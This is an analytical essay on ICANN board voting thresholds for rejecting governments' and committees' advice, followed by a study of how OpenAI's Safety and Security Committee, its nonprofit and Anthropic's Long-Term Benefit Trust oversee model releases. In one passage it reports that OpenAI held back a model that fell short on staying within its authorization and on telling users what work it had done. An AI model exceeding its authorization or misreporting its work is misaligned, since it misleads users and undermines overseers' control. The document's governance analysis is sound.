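ICANN's board can reject the SSAC's advice by an ordinary majority, provided it explains why. It needs the votes of at least 60 percent of its members to reject consensus advice from the GAC, which represents governments, and more than two thirds to reject a policy that the council for generic names passed by a supermajority.

### How the board rejects governments' advice

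Section 12.2(a)(x) of ICANN's bylaws applies the 60 percent threshold for rejection only to "GAC Consensus Advice", which governments on the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) adopt by general agreement with no formal objection. The GAC must tell the board whether its advice has this status. A formal objection from one government is enough to prevent it, however many others are in favour.

Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* (2017) describes how GAC members sorted their communications into three kinds. The full procedure applies to consensus advice. If advice drew an objection, the board must still take it into account and give reasons for departing from it, but needs only an ordinary majority to reject it. If governments cannot agree on any advice, the GAC can pass on the range of views.

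If the board wants to sign a contract that GAC consensus advice opposes, it must tell the GAC why, and at least 60 percent of the board must vote to reject the advice. The two sides must then try in good faith to find a mutually acceptable solution. If they fail, the board may go ahead under section 12.2(a)(xi), but its final decision must again explain why it did not follow the advice. Under the bylaws, the talks should be "timely and efficient", but there is no deadline. Governments keep all their domestic powers, so one that supported the rejected advice can still regulate the companies involved.

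### How the board rejects the council's policy

The council for generic names has a stronger position. Under section 9 of Annex A to the bylaws, the board must adopt a policy that the council passed by a supermajority, unless more than two thirds of the board find that it is not in the best interests of ICANN or its community. If the council passed the policy by a smaller margin, a majority of the board can reject it.

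Whenever the board rejects a recommendation, it has to send the council a written statement of its reasons and discuss it with the council. The council then confirms or changes its recommendation. If a supermajority of the council supports the confirmed or changed version, the board needs a vote of more than two thirds to reject it.

Such a policy goes through when too few directors oppose it, but governments' advice doesn't become a decision by default. The bylaws only prevent the board from rejecting the advice with a majority smaller than 60 percent. The rule therefore has most force when governments ask the board *not* to do something. If they advise against a contract and fewer than 60 percent of directors vote to reject the advice, the contract has to wait. If they advise the board to start a new programme, a majority of directors must still vote for the programme, and the board can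 delay that vote.

### Ten votes or eleven

ICANN's board has 16 voting directors, and an ordinary decision takes nine votes. Rejecting the governments' consensus advice takes ten votes (60 percent of 16 is 9.6), and rejecting the council's policy takes eleven (two thirds of 16 is about 10.7). Eight directors can therefore block an ordinary motion, seven can block a rejection of the governments' advice, and six can block a rejection of the council's policy.

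These figures assume that every director attends. Under section 2.1, a "vote of the Board" counts only the directors present unless a rule refers to "all Directors". Neither of these rules does. When every seat is filled, the board can meet with as few as nine directors present.

| Directors present | Ordinary majority | To reject GAC consensus advice | To reject council supermajority policy |
|---|---|---|---|
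| 16 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 15 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The 60 percent rule never adds more than one vote to an ordinary majority, and with ten directors present it adds none. Because the threshold is a share of the directors present, abstaining has the same effect as voting against rejection. A director who leaves the room either lowers the number of votes needed or leaves it unchanged.

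The two rules can also conflict. For example, the council might pass a policy by a supermajority, governments might oppose it in consensus advice, and the directors might split nine to seven in the council's favor. The board would have to adopt the policy, because fewer than eleven directors oppose it, but it could not reject the governments' advice, because fewer than ten want to. Neither rule specifies which takes precedence, so the directors would have to keep talking until someone changed position.

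### How the threshold came to be 60 percent

Until 2016, the board could reject advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) by a simple majority. It then had to seek a mutually acceptable solution, even if many governments had opposed the advice.

A joint working group of the board and the GAC wanted to raise the threshold to two thirds, to match the rule for council policy. ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (2014), posted for comment that August, would have required two thirds of all directors eligible to vote. CircleID's *Radical Shift of Power Proposed at ICANN* (2014) called the proposal "draconian" and warned of a "governmental veto" over every key decision. Murphy's *ICANN ditches plan to give governments more power* (2015) reported that ICANN's chief executive had told a US Senate committee the plan was "off the table".

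The question came up again within months, when the working group on ICANN's accountability was designing the Empowered Community. Some governments had said they wanted the GAC to move away from consensus, and a simple majority of its members could make the change. The group feared that the GAC would then send the board advice passed by majority vote. Since the board had to negotiate over any advice it declined, it might have to arbitrate between governments that disagreed. According to CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 11* (2016), the US government treated this scenario as a direct test of its condition that the reform should not significantly expand governments' role.

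The group first proposed that the duty to negotiate apply only to consensus advice. An earlier draft, CCWG-Accountability's *Recommendation #12*, argued that this limit would also give governments a strong incentive to keep seeking consensus. Several governments objected. In October 2015 the GAC listed points it had considered, including each committee's freedom to define consensus for itself and the old proposal for a two-thirds threshold.

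Three proposals followed that autumn:

- Brazil wanted each committee to define its own consensus and the board to need more than two thirds to reject the GAC's. Others thought this would bind the board more tightly without ensuring that the GAC kept working by consensus.
- Denmark and a group of European governments proposed two tiers. Rejecting advice with no objections would take two thirds of the board, and a simple majority could reject advice that only a very small minority of governments opposed.
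- A compromise of 24 November dropped the supermajority. It would have let a simple majority reject advice that had broad support and no significant objection.

None of the earlier proposals for the ICANN board's voting threshold won enough support. The accountability group's third draft kept the requirement for a two-thirds vote to reject advice adopted without formal objection, but the group could not agree on that either. In February 2016 it settled on 60 percent.

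With all 16 directors present, the change from two thirds to 60 percent lowered the number of votes needed to reject GAC advice from 11 to 10. The GAC gave up more in the other half of the bargain by losing its vote on community challenges to board decisions based on its consensus advice. The board must state in its resolution when such advice was a material factor. The GAC can still speak in these disputes, and it keeps its vote when the decision was based on other advice, which the board can reject more easily.

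Some dissenters thought the settlement discriminated against governments. Others thought a committee whose advice has privileged status should have no vote in the Empowered Community.

Requiring full consensus created a different risk, that one government could block advice every other government wanted. CCWG-Accountability suggested that the GAC could stop a country from maintaining an objection that no other country joined. The GAC's *Operating Principles* (2025) revised principles 21 and 31, but principle 47 defines consensus.

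### .xxx: nine votes out of sixteen

Before these changes, the board had openly overruled governments once. The company ICM Registry had applied to run .xxx, a domain for adult websites. ICANN rejected the application in 2007, but an independent review panel criticised how the board had handled it, and the board reconsidered it in 2010.

In December 2010 the board accepted that a contract with ICM would conflict with three items of GAC advice and opened formal consultations (ICANN, *Approval of ICM Registry Application for .XXX*, 2011). In its final advice, the GAC (2011) reported that some members neither endorsed nor opposed the domain, while others were "emphatically opposed". It also warned that some governments might block .xxx, and relayed experts' concern that blocking could threaten the stability of the naming system. The talks produced no agreement. On 18 March 2011 the board approved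 the contract and published its reasons. Murphy's *How ICANN overruled governments on .xxx* (2011) described the decision as the first time ICANN had explicitly overruled governments.

eWeek's *ICANN Approves .XXX Domain for Adult Web Content* (2011) reported the vote as nine to three, with four abstentions. The Internet Commerce Association's *ICANN Board Locks Down New gTLD Timeline, Approves .XXX Contract* gives four against and three abstentions. The difference doesn't affect the arithmetic, because both counts have nine of 16 directors in favour. That is 56.25 percent, enough in 2011 but one vote short of today's threshold.

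The current rule might not have stopped .xxx. According to eWeek, two of the directors who abstained cited possible conflicts of interest. If those two had left the room, 14 directors would have been present and nine votes would have been enough. The two-thirds rule proposed in 2014 would have been harder to satisfy, requiring ten votes from 14 eligible directors and eleven from 16.

The advice also probably would not qualify as consensus advice now. Governments seem to have agreed on how to describe their disagreement, but not on asking for the domain to be refused. If so, a simple majority would still be enough to go ahead.

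ICANN's *Transcript of Director Voting Statements for Resolutions 2011.03.18.23* (2011) includes several directors' explanations of their votes. George Sadowsky voted against the contract for several reasons, including weak evidence of support from the adult industry and the danger that blocking would fragment the naming system. Katim Touray gave only one reason, that setting the GAC's advice aside would poison ICANN's relations with governments, some of which already wanted to move its work to international bodies. Bertrand de la Chapelle shared many of these concerns but voted in favour, partly because a refusal would only prolong the dispute and someone could later apply for a .xxx with fewer restrictions.

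Touray's vote is good evidence that governments could sway a director without any supermajority rule. The threat of losing ICANN's role altogether was enough.

### .amazon and independent review

Amazon applied for the .amazon domain, and governments objected because the name is also that of a region. The GAC advised that the applications should not proceed. The board accepted this advice in 2014, and Amazon challenged the decision through independent review.

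Independent review is ICANN's form of arbitration. Under section 4.3 of the current bylaws, anyone directly harmed by a breach of ICANN's articles or bylaws can bring a claim, including over something the board did on a committee's advice. ICANN and the claimant each choose one member of a three-person panel, and those two choose the third. The panel looks at the facts afresh and decides by majority, normally within six months. The panel may not replace the directors' reasonable judgement with its own when a claim concerns their fiduciary duties. Its decisions are final and binding as far as the law allows, subject to an appeal to the full standing panel, and a claimant can ask a court to enforce them.

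In Amazon's case, the panel recommended that the board promptly reconsider the applications and judge for itself whether there were sound public-policy reasons to refuse them. The panel did not decide that Amazon should get the domain. BTW Media, an online publication, concludes that the board could not let the GAC decide for it, however legitimate the governments' concerns were.

In October 2017 the board asked the GAC for more information about the merits of its objection. It then spent well over a year looking for a solution that Amazon and the countries of the Amazon basin could accept. In May 2019 it found Amazon's proposed commitments acceptable and told staff to continue processing the applications, although some governments were still unhappy.

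The board needs its own reasons for accepting or rejecting advice, even when it has enough votes. If all 16 directors adopt the GAC's advice without examining it, they meet every voting requirement but may still lose an independent review.

### Auctions: a rejection that both sides accepted

Sometimes several applicants want the same new domain ending, or endings too similar to coexist. If they cannot agree, ICANN can hold an auction as a last resort. In June 2023 the GAC advised the board to avoid such auctions between commercial and non-commercial applicants, and suggested exploring alternatives such as drawing lots. ICANN's page on the consultation that followed has the exact wording.

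The board waited while it considered related policy recommendations. On 8 June 2024 it announced that its plans were, or might be, inconsistent with the advice. According to BTW Media, the board gave three reasons: staff would struggle to tell commercial applications from non-commercial ones, drawing lots might be unlawful, and ICANN had already adopted policy recommendations that kept the auctions.

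The board and the GAC held a consultation call on 3 September, and the wider community discussed alternatives. The eventual solution let applicants name a replacement ending, so that fewer would compete for the same one, and kept auctions for the remaining conflicts. On 26 January 2025 the board formally rejected the advice as first written and adopted the replacement scheme, which the GAC had accepted.

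The bylaws describe rejection followed by negotiation, but here the board gave notice, negotiated and then rejected the advice. This order makes a supermajority much easier to reach, because governments have already accepted the alternative by the time directors vote. The process took 19 months from the original advice. That delay was tolerable because the auctions were for a future round of applications, but it would be a serious problem if the board had to act quickly.

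The board adopted neither the rule governments asked for nor its own original plan. The scheme may help applicants with little money, but how often they use it won't be known until the next round.

### Is a supermajority rule a veto?

Ten of ICANN's 16 directors can reject the GAC's advice, and if talks then fail, the board can go ahead. The GAC therefore has no veto in the strict sense, which would let it stop a decision however many directors supported it. Governments also cannot supply the blocking votes themselves, because Section 7.4 of the bylaws bars government officials from serving as directors and the GAC's liaison to the board has no vote. To stop a decision at a full meeting, governments have to persuade seven directors, who owe their duties to ICANN. If a simple majority could reject the advice, they would have to persuade eight.

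The board could even remove the rule, because it is not one of the Fundamental Bylaws. Two thirds of all directors could amend it unless the Empowered Community rejected the change, and the GAC has only one of the community's five votes.

The better argument for calling the rule a veto is that it can affect decisions before anyone votes. The chair may know that only nine directors would reject the advice and never call a vote. Staff may drop a proposal because they expect a long consultation. BTW Media calls this "veto pressure" and adds that directors must consider delay, diplomatic friction and the chance that governments will regulate the same matter themselves.

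Much of that pressure would remain if the threshold went back to a simple majority. At a full meeting, the 60 percent rule changes the result only when exactly nine directors want to reject the advice. That case is narrow, though nine directors did vote for .xxx. The duty to negotiate probably has more effect, because it applies after every rejection of consensus advice, including a unanimous one.

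The number of rejections does not measure how strong the pressure on the board is. Ten years without a rejection could mean that governments gave good advice, or that directors avoided fights they expected to lose. A long list of rejections would be no clearer, because it would include the auction case, in which both sides accepted the outcome. The board's 2014 decision on .amazon would count as an acceptance, although the board later allowed the applications to continue.

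Better evidence would come from comparing what staff proposed before the advice arrived with what the board finally considered. BTW Media suggests ICANN should record the alternatives it considered for each piece of advice, along with the number of directors eligible to vote, the abstentions and what changed during consultation. Interviews could help too, though directors have a reason to say they were persuaded rather than pressured. Without such records, it is hard to test either the claim that governments control the board or the claim that the rule makes no difference.

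### Why governments have this protection and technical committees do not

The board needs only a simple majority to reject advice from the SSAC or the RSSAC, and it has no duty to negotiate with them afterwards. CCWG-Accountability noted that the board's duty to seek a mutually acceptable solution applied only to GAC advice.

One reason offered for treating governments differently is that they are responsible for public policy, which the bylaws recognise among ICANN's core values. Another is that governments can pass laws that bind the companies ICANN deals with, so ICANN has a lot to gain from reaching agreement with them first. Supporters also pointed to the two-thirds rule for council policy and asked for equal treatment. Governments rarely agree, so advice to which none of them objects has passed a demanding test.

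These are reasons to take governments seriously, but none of them depends on governments knowing more than the board. The argument from equal treatment is the weakest, because registries, registrars and users take part in the long process that produces the council's policies, and governments' advice doesn't have to go through a similar process. ICANN also uses supermajorities to protect recommendations from bodies without public authority. Under section 27.1 of the bylaws, the board needs a two-thirds vote to find that a recommendation from the accountability group's second phase of work is against the global public interest. Even then, the board must open a dialogue with the group.

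The bylaws let the Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) set its own procedures, so extending the higher voting threshold to its advice would require a rule defining how much agreement among its members triggers the threshold. The board appoints those members and might choose more cautious ones if their advice became harder to reject.

The SSAC can already seek independent review. If the board left its advice unanswered for years, the committee could claim a breach of the duty to respond, and ICANN could not object that the committee lacks legal personhood. But the committee would have to show that the breach had directly harmed it, which is difficult when the people at risk are internet users. A successful claim would establish that the board owed an answer, and the board could then reject the advice by a simple majority.

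The difference is hardest to defend when both committees address the same technical question. The GAC's advice on .xxx included a warning about the stability of the naming system, which is the SSAC's subject. With all directors present, the board would need ten votes to reject that warning today if it came as GAC consensus advice, but nine if it came from the SSAC.

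## Power to halt a release and power to choose directors

ICANN's expert committees can object to the board's decisions but can't block them. OpenAI has a committee that can halt the release of a new AI model. Anthropic has a trust that has no direct say over releases but can elect and remove most of the directors. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a legal study of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, quotes all three companies promising to benefit humanity. The committee and the trust are supposed to hold OpenAI and Anthropic to that promise when keeping it would cost money.

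### From recommending to blocking

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions, with the first set due in 90 days (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it, so he was advising the board on how well his own company handled risk.

Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024) reported that the committee had gained the power to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until OpenAI dealt with its concerns. The board granted these powers in a written resolution dated 15 September 2024.

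OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business. It wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. Both had standing to intervene because their states supervise charities. In late October 2025, each agreed not to object to the restructuring in exchange for a long list of commitments. Rob Bonta said the concessions would ensure that safety came first, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

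Kolter told Fortune (2025) that they largely confirmed authority the committee already had. He is probably right about the powers themselves, but until then the board could have revoked them with another resolution, without telling anyone outside.

### What the committee can stop

The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the committee in the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, rather than in the company whose models it reviews. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI writes those thresholds in advance, and an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models against them. The committee can also stop a new model that is dangerous in a way nobody thought to write a threshold for.

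The agreement also commits the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Delaware law lets a company promise a stockholder that it will get another body's consent before acting, and the contract fits this rule because the nonprofit owns stock in the company.

An approval right would also delay the release of a model that the committee hasn't had time to examine, while a power to halt would not. The word "effective" in the promise could mean a formal right of consent, or only that the company in practice doesn't release a model over the committee's objection.

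The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the company. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives everything the board regularly receives, plus anything else the board sees about safety and security. ICANN's technical liaisons have a similar non-voting seat. The chair's right to information covers only what reaches the company's board. If managers withhold a failed test from the board, the chair won't learn of it this way either, and the committee will have to know enough to ask about it.

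The nonprofit also holds a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can remove them too, but Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, concluded from OpenAI's corporate filings that this right isn't exclusive, so presumably other stockholders can also dismiss a director. On paper, then, OpenAI's nonprofit has both a committee that can stop a release and the same kind of power over directors as Anthropic's trust.

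### Deciding on the mission alone

Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily balance its mission against stockholders' financial interests. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most work) benefits all of humanity. The rule covers the company's board and the members of the Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it the most important concession that the attorneys general won.

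The rule is strong on paper, but it doesn't always favour caution. It removes profit as a reason to release a risky model but leaves directors free to release it for other reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, arguing that the future would be safer with power over AI widely distributed. A director who sincerely believes this could vote for an early release with only the mission in mind.

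The rule is also hard to enforce. Directors who did consider revenue are unlikely to record it in the minutes. The rule applies only to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what that includes, so a board could avoid the rule by treating a decision as commercial. Not For Private Gain asked, for example, whether the committee had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

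### The unpublished contract

The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract containing the approval right and of any important amendment, but the public is not. OpenAI hasn't published the contract, the September 2024 resolution defining the committee's authority, or the agreement under which the company lends the nonprofit staff and technology.

Without these documents, outsiders can't tell how strong the committee is. They don't know how many members must agree to stop a model, how much notice the company must give them, or what happens if they haven't decided by the planned release date. They also don't know whether the approval right covers training and testing before a model is ready for release. The agreement suggests it does, because it describes the committee's oversight as extending to "model development and deployment", but the explicit power to halt refers only to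 releases.

The documents would also show how easily OpenAI could weaken the arrangement. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't say that the attorney general must approve the change. The agreement does, however, commit OpenAI to the committee's power to halt releases, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. If OpenAI took that power away, the attorney general could go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which has jurisdiction over disputes.

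The Class N shares are less secure. The nonprofit's board can decide to give them up, which would end its right to appoint the company's directors. It must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control or to an amendment that materially reduces the shares' rights. That is enough time for the attorney general to prepare a lawsuit, but the notice requirement doesn't include a right to veto the decision.

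### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against Altman and the company. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter told the court the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and the wait had delayed the model. Kolter also said that the committee met no pushback when it used its authority.

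The informal delays may be more informative than the formal ones. A question from the committee delays a release only if OpenAI waits for the answer, so this testimony is fairly good evidence that OpenAI treats the committee's review as a step it can't skip. It supports the stronger reading of "effective approval right", at least as a description of practice.

The two formal requests are harder to assess. Kolter didn't identify the models in the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes, and the coalition says it lacks details of when and why the committee acted. "Requested" is also weaker than the agreement's wording, which lets the committee *require* measures, though Kolter may have been describing an order politely. The company agreed both times, so it is still unknown what would happen if OpenAI strongly wanted to release a model and the committee refused.

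The public learned of the delays because of a lawsuit about something else. The 2025 agreement does not specifically require OpenAI to announce that the committee has halted a model's release.

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The public evidence points to the company's own staff as the source of the decision, which is a reason not to count it as a third success for the committee. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI made the decision after its researchers voiced concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained it publicly. In a fuller statement to CBS News, reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on telling users what work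 it had done. Neither account mentions the committee.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral decision" but argues that a private company shouldn't make it. The committee may have reviewed the model and agreed with the staff, or managers may have withdrawn it because they expected the committee to refuse, but there is no public evidence for either explanation. The model can't be one of the two that Kolter described, because he testified more than four months earlier.

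If the staff did decide alone, the episode is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's management but provides no evidence about the committee. A committee's veto matters most when managers want to go ahead with a release, and in this case the managers did not want to.

### Part-time members on overlapping boards

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain published a review of roughly the first ten months of OpenAI's operation under the agreements. Staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the review. They consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, but they treat the committee's power to halt releases as real. They object that the committee may not be in a position to use that power well.

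All the committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people to run its grants but still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he was not quite admitting that the nonprofit does no oversight, but his description is odd given that the nonprofit's committee can stop the company's products.

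The agreement addresses this by requiring the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So a committee that wants five engineers to check the company's tests can probably get them if the nonprofit's board backs the request. But the engineers might still be company employees whose careers depend on the company's managers.

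The coalition's other main criticism concerns that board. At the time of its review, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Adam D'Angelo, one of the committee's first members, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major customer of OpenAI. All the directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so if they used the nonprofit's power to dismiss that board, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. The agreement requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each organisation, which seems a weak remedy for a conflict of this size.

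The coalition could not establish how much the committee knows about problems inside the company. After a serious security incident during model testing in July 2026, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but the coalition found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

### The second nonprofit-only director

The agreement gave OpenAI a year to find at least one more director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced one on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

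*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, concedes that the appointment met the requirement, "but just barely", because it came close to the deadline. It also objects that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors don't sit on the company's board. But the review overstates what the agreement demands. It says the nonprofit must properly staff and resource the committee, whereas the agreement obliges the company to provide what the nonprofit reasonably requires and doesn't specify any staff for the committee.

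The appointment changes the committee more than the board. In late 2025 the committee had four members, three of whom sat on both boards. If those three have stayed, two of the five current members serve only the nonprofit, and the other three could still outvote them if the committee decides by majority. Christiano adds expertise to the committee but probably won't serve on it full-time, because he is keeping a post at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and model evaluations.

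In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) doubts that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano endorses neither OpenAI's safety practices nor the criticisms of them, and asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. That standard is sensible, but the committee itself can't yet meet it because its contract and most of its decisions are secret.

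OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the September criticisms point by point. The closest it came was when the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment and argued that its governance is stronger with people who will challenge prevailing assumptions. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, writes that the committee has the final say on new models. The article adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, and that OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view.

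### Reports to the public and the attorney general

OpenAI's company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was probably due a year later. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote its review in September 2026, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one since. The report could omit the committee entirely, because the agreement only requires it to cover progress towards the mission. The coalition wants the report to cover when the committee stopped or delayed a model, how the committee learns of incidents, and how much money and staff it has.

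Senior people from OpenAI must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's committees must be available twice a year. The company must also provide timely information about its operations for these meetings. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to examine transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control, so the agreement provides no money for an outside expert to examine a model.

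In November 2026 California's attorney general sued both the nonprofit and the company over how OpenAI develops and tests its models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The suit rests on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law rather than on a breach of the 2025 agreement. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to, and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

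The court hasn't decided who is right. But if the allegation is even partly true, an official with a signed agreement and a right to regular meetings still had to use subpoenas and then go to court, and members of the public have far fewer legal powers.

### Anthropic's trust and its shares

Anthropic was never a charity, so it had no restructuring to negotiate with an attorney general, and its founders designed their own check. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company is a Delaware public benefit corporation and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of its shares, Class T. These shares let the trustees elect a number of directors that grows over time.

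Anthropic created the shares by amending its charter at the close of a funding round in 2023. The trust's seats increased with time and as the company raised money, up to a majority of the board. The trust can also remove the directors it elects. It was designed for five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and its rules aim to keep them free of any financial interest in Anthropic. The trust looks better on financial independence than OpenAI's nonprofit, where most directors have business ties to the company or its market.

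The trustees have no direct power over releases. If they thought a new model was unsafe, they could advise against releasing it, since Anthropic describes advising the board and the company's leaders as part of the trust's job, but the advice is not binding. They could then tell the directors they chose how worried they were, and finally replace those directors. That is a slow way to stop a release, and the new directors would still have to persuade or outvote the rest of the board.

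The new directors would also decide under a different legal standard from OpenAI's. Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic may pursue stockholders' financial interests together with the mission and the interests of people the company affects. They can therefore lawfully consider the revenue a delay would cost, even on a question of safety, which OpenAI's directors cannot do, at least on paper.

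The trust has more power than OpenAI's committee over long-term decisions. A board chooses the chief executive and approves the strategy, so a majority elected by the trust could change which models Anthropic builds. OpenAI's committee has no comparable power, although the nonprofit above it does. The trust's visible record consists of appointments. Anthropic announced, for example, that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan to the board, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. That experience is relevant to deciding when a risky product is ready, but it isn't expertise in AI. The trust seems to look for directors who can judge technical advice well, rather than people who could write it.

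Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which is within the company, whereas OpenAI's sits in a separate nonprofit. Trust-elected directors may serve on such a committee, and this is probably the trust's most direct way to influence a decision about a particular model. Those directors still use their own judgement.

### Who could change the trust

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on matters other than the trust's directors, so outside investors cannot outvote them, however much those investors have put in. Control of the company is therefore split between the trust, which picks most of the board, and the founders, who can carry an ordinary stockholder vote.

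The founders also matter to the trust's survival. Anthropic's original design included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Because the trust was an experiment, the company wanted a way out if the trustees behaved badly. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats.

If such a vote counts the founders' full 50.1 percent, investors can't abolish the trust without them. The founders can't do it alone either. They would need about a third of the remaining votes for a two-thirds majority and about 70 percent of them for an 85 percent majority. The trust is therefore well protected against impatient investors but much less so against founders and investors who agree. They are most likely to agree when a delay would be very expensive for all shareholders.

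Directors elected by the trust might still block the change by refusing to propose it, because under Delaware law a charter amendment ordinarily starts with the board. The failsafe provisions may prevent this, depending on how the charter, the bylaws and the trust agreement interact.

Critics complain that outsiders can't tell how much power Anthropic's trust really has. Some who have studied the company's charter couldn't work out how stockholders would call a vote to undo the Class T shares once the trust had filled its seats. They also asked whether a separate voting agreement might let somebody else direct the trust's votes. Either answer could affect the trust's power, and the natural place to look for both would be its agreement with the company.

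Anthropic's main public answer is its own account of the trust, in which it explains the share class, the phasing-in and the failsafe in general terms and says openly that the arrangement is experimental. That answers the charge that the company hid the failsafe, but Anthropic doesn't disclose there what the trustees have advised, whether the board listened, or whether the trustees have ever threatened to remove a director. If the trust persuaded Anthropic to postpone a model, the public might never hear of it unless somebody had to testify, as happened at OpenAI.

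## Reporting to the board in AI companies

Most of the people who find problems with a new AI model can't stop its release. They write a report, a manager decides what to do about it, and the board may not find out. If the board must be told, these advisers gain some influence, because a manager who rejects their advice knows that the directors may ask why. Frontier AI companies set out who gets which report in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on testing models for dangerous abilities and responding to the results.

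### A finding at OpenAI

Suppose testers at OpenAI find that a new model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that ability meets the "High" threshold, so the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, receives a report of the test results. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and it can ask for further tests first. Staff then describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and recommend better ones.

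The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person can reject the group's recommendation and accept the risk, or decide without the group. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster", so it couldn't hold up the release by withholding its advice, even if it wanted another month to study the weapons tests. Management also appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. A chair who keeps recommending delay may not get another term.

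The group has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This matters because nobody has to write either report about a model the framework doesn't cover.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review management's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse those decisions. But OpenAI's framework offers the committee only "visibility into processes", with no promise to tell it whenever a manager rejects the group's advice, so the committee may have to ask about rejections. The unpublished contract behind the committee's approval right could require OpenAI to tell it more.

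OpenAI commits to recording the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the recommendation. It does not commit to recording why a manager rejected the recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, partly addresses this. It requires the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, "as informed by" the group's recommendations. A manager who overruled the group would therefore have to record some explanation, though it might not mention the disagreement.

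| Step at OpenAI | Who can say no | Record the frameworks promise |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports | The group, but only as advice | Its decision and reasoning |
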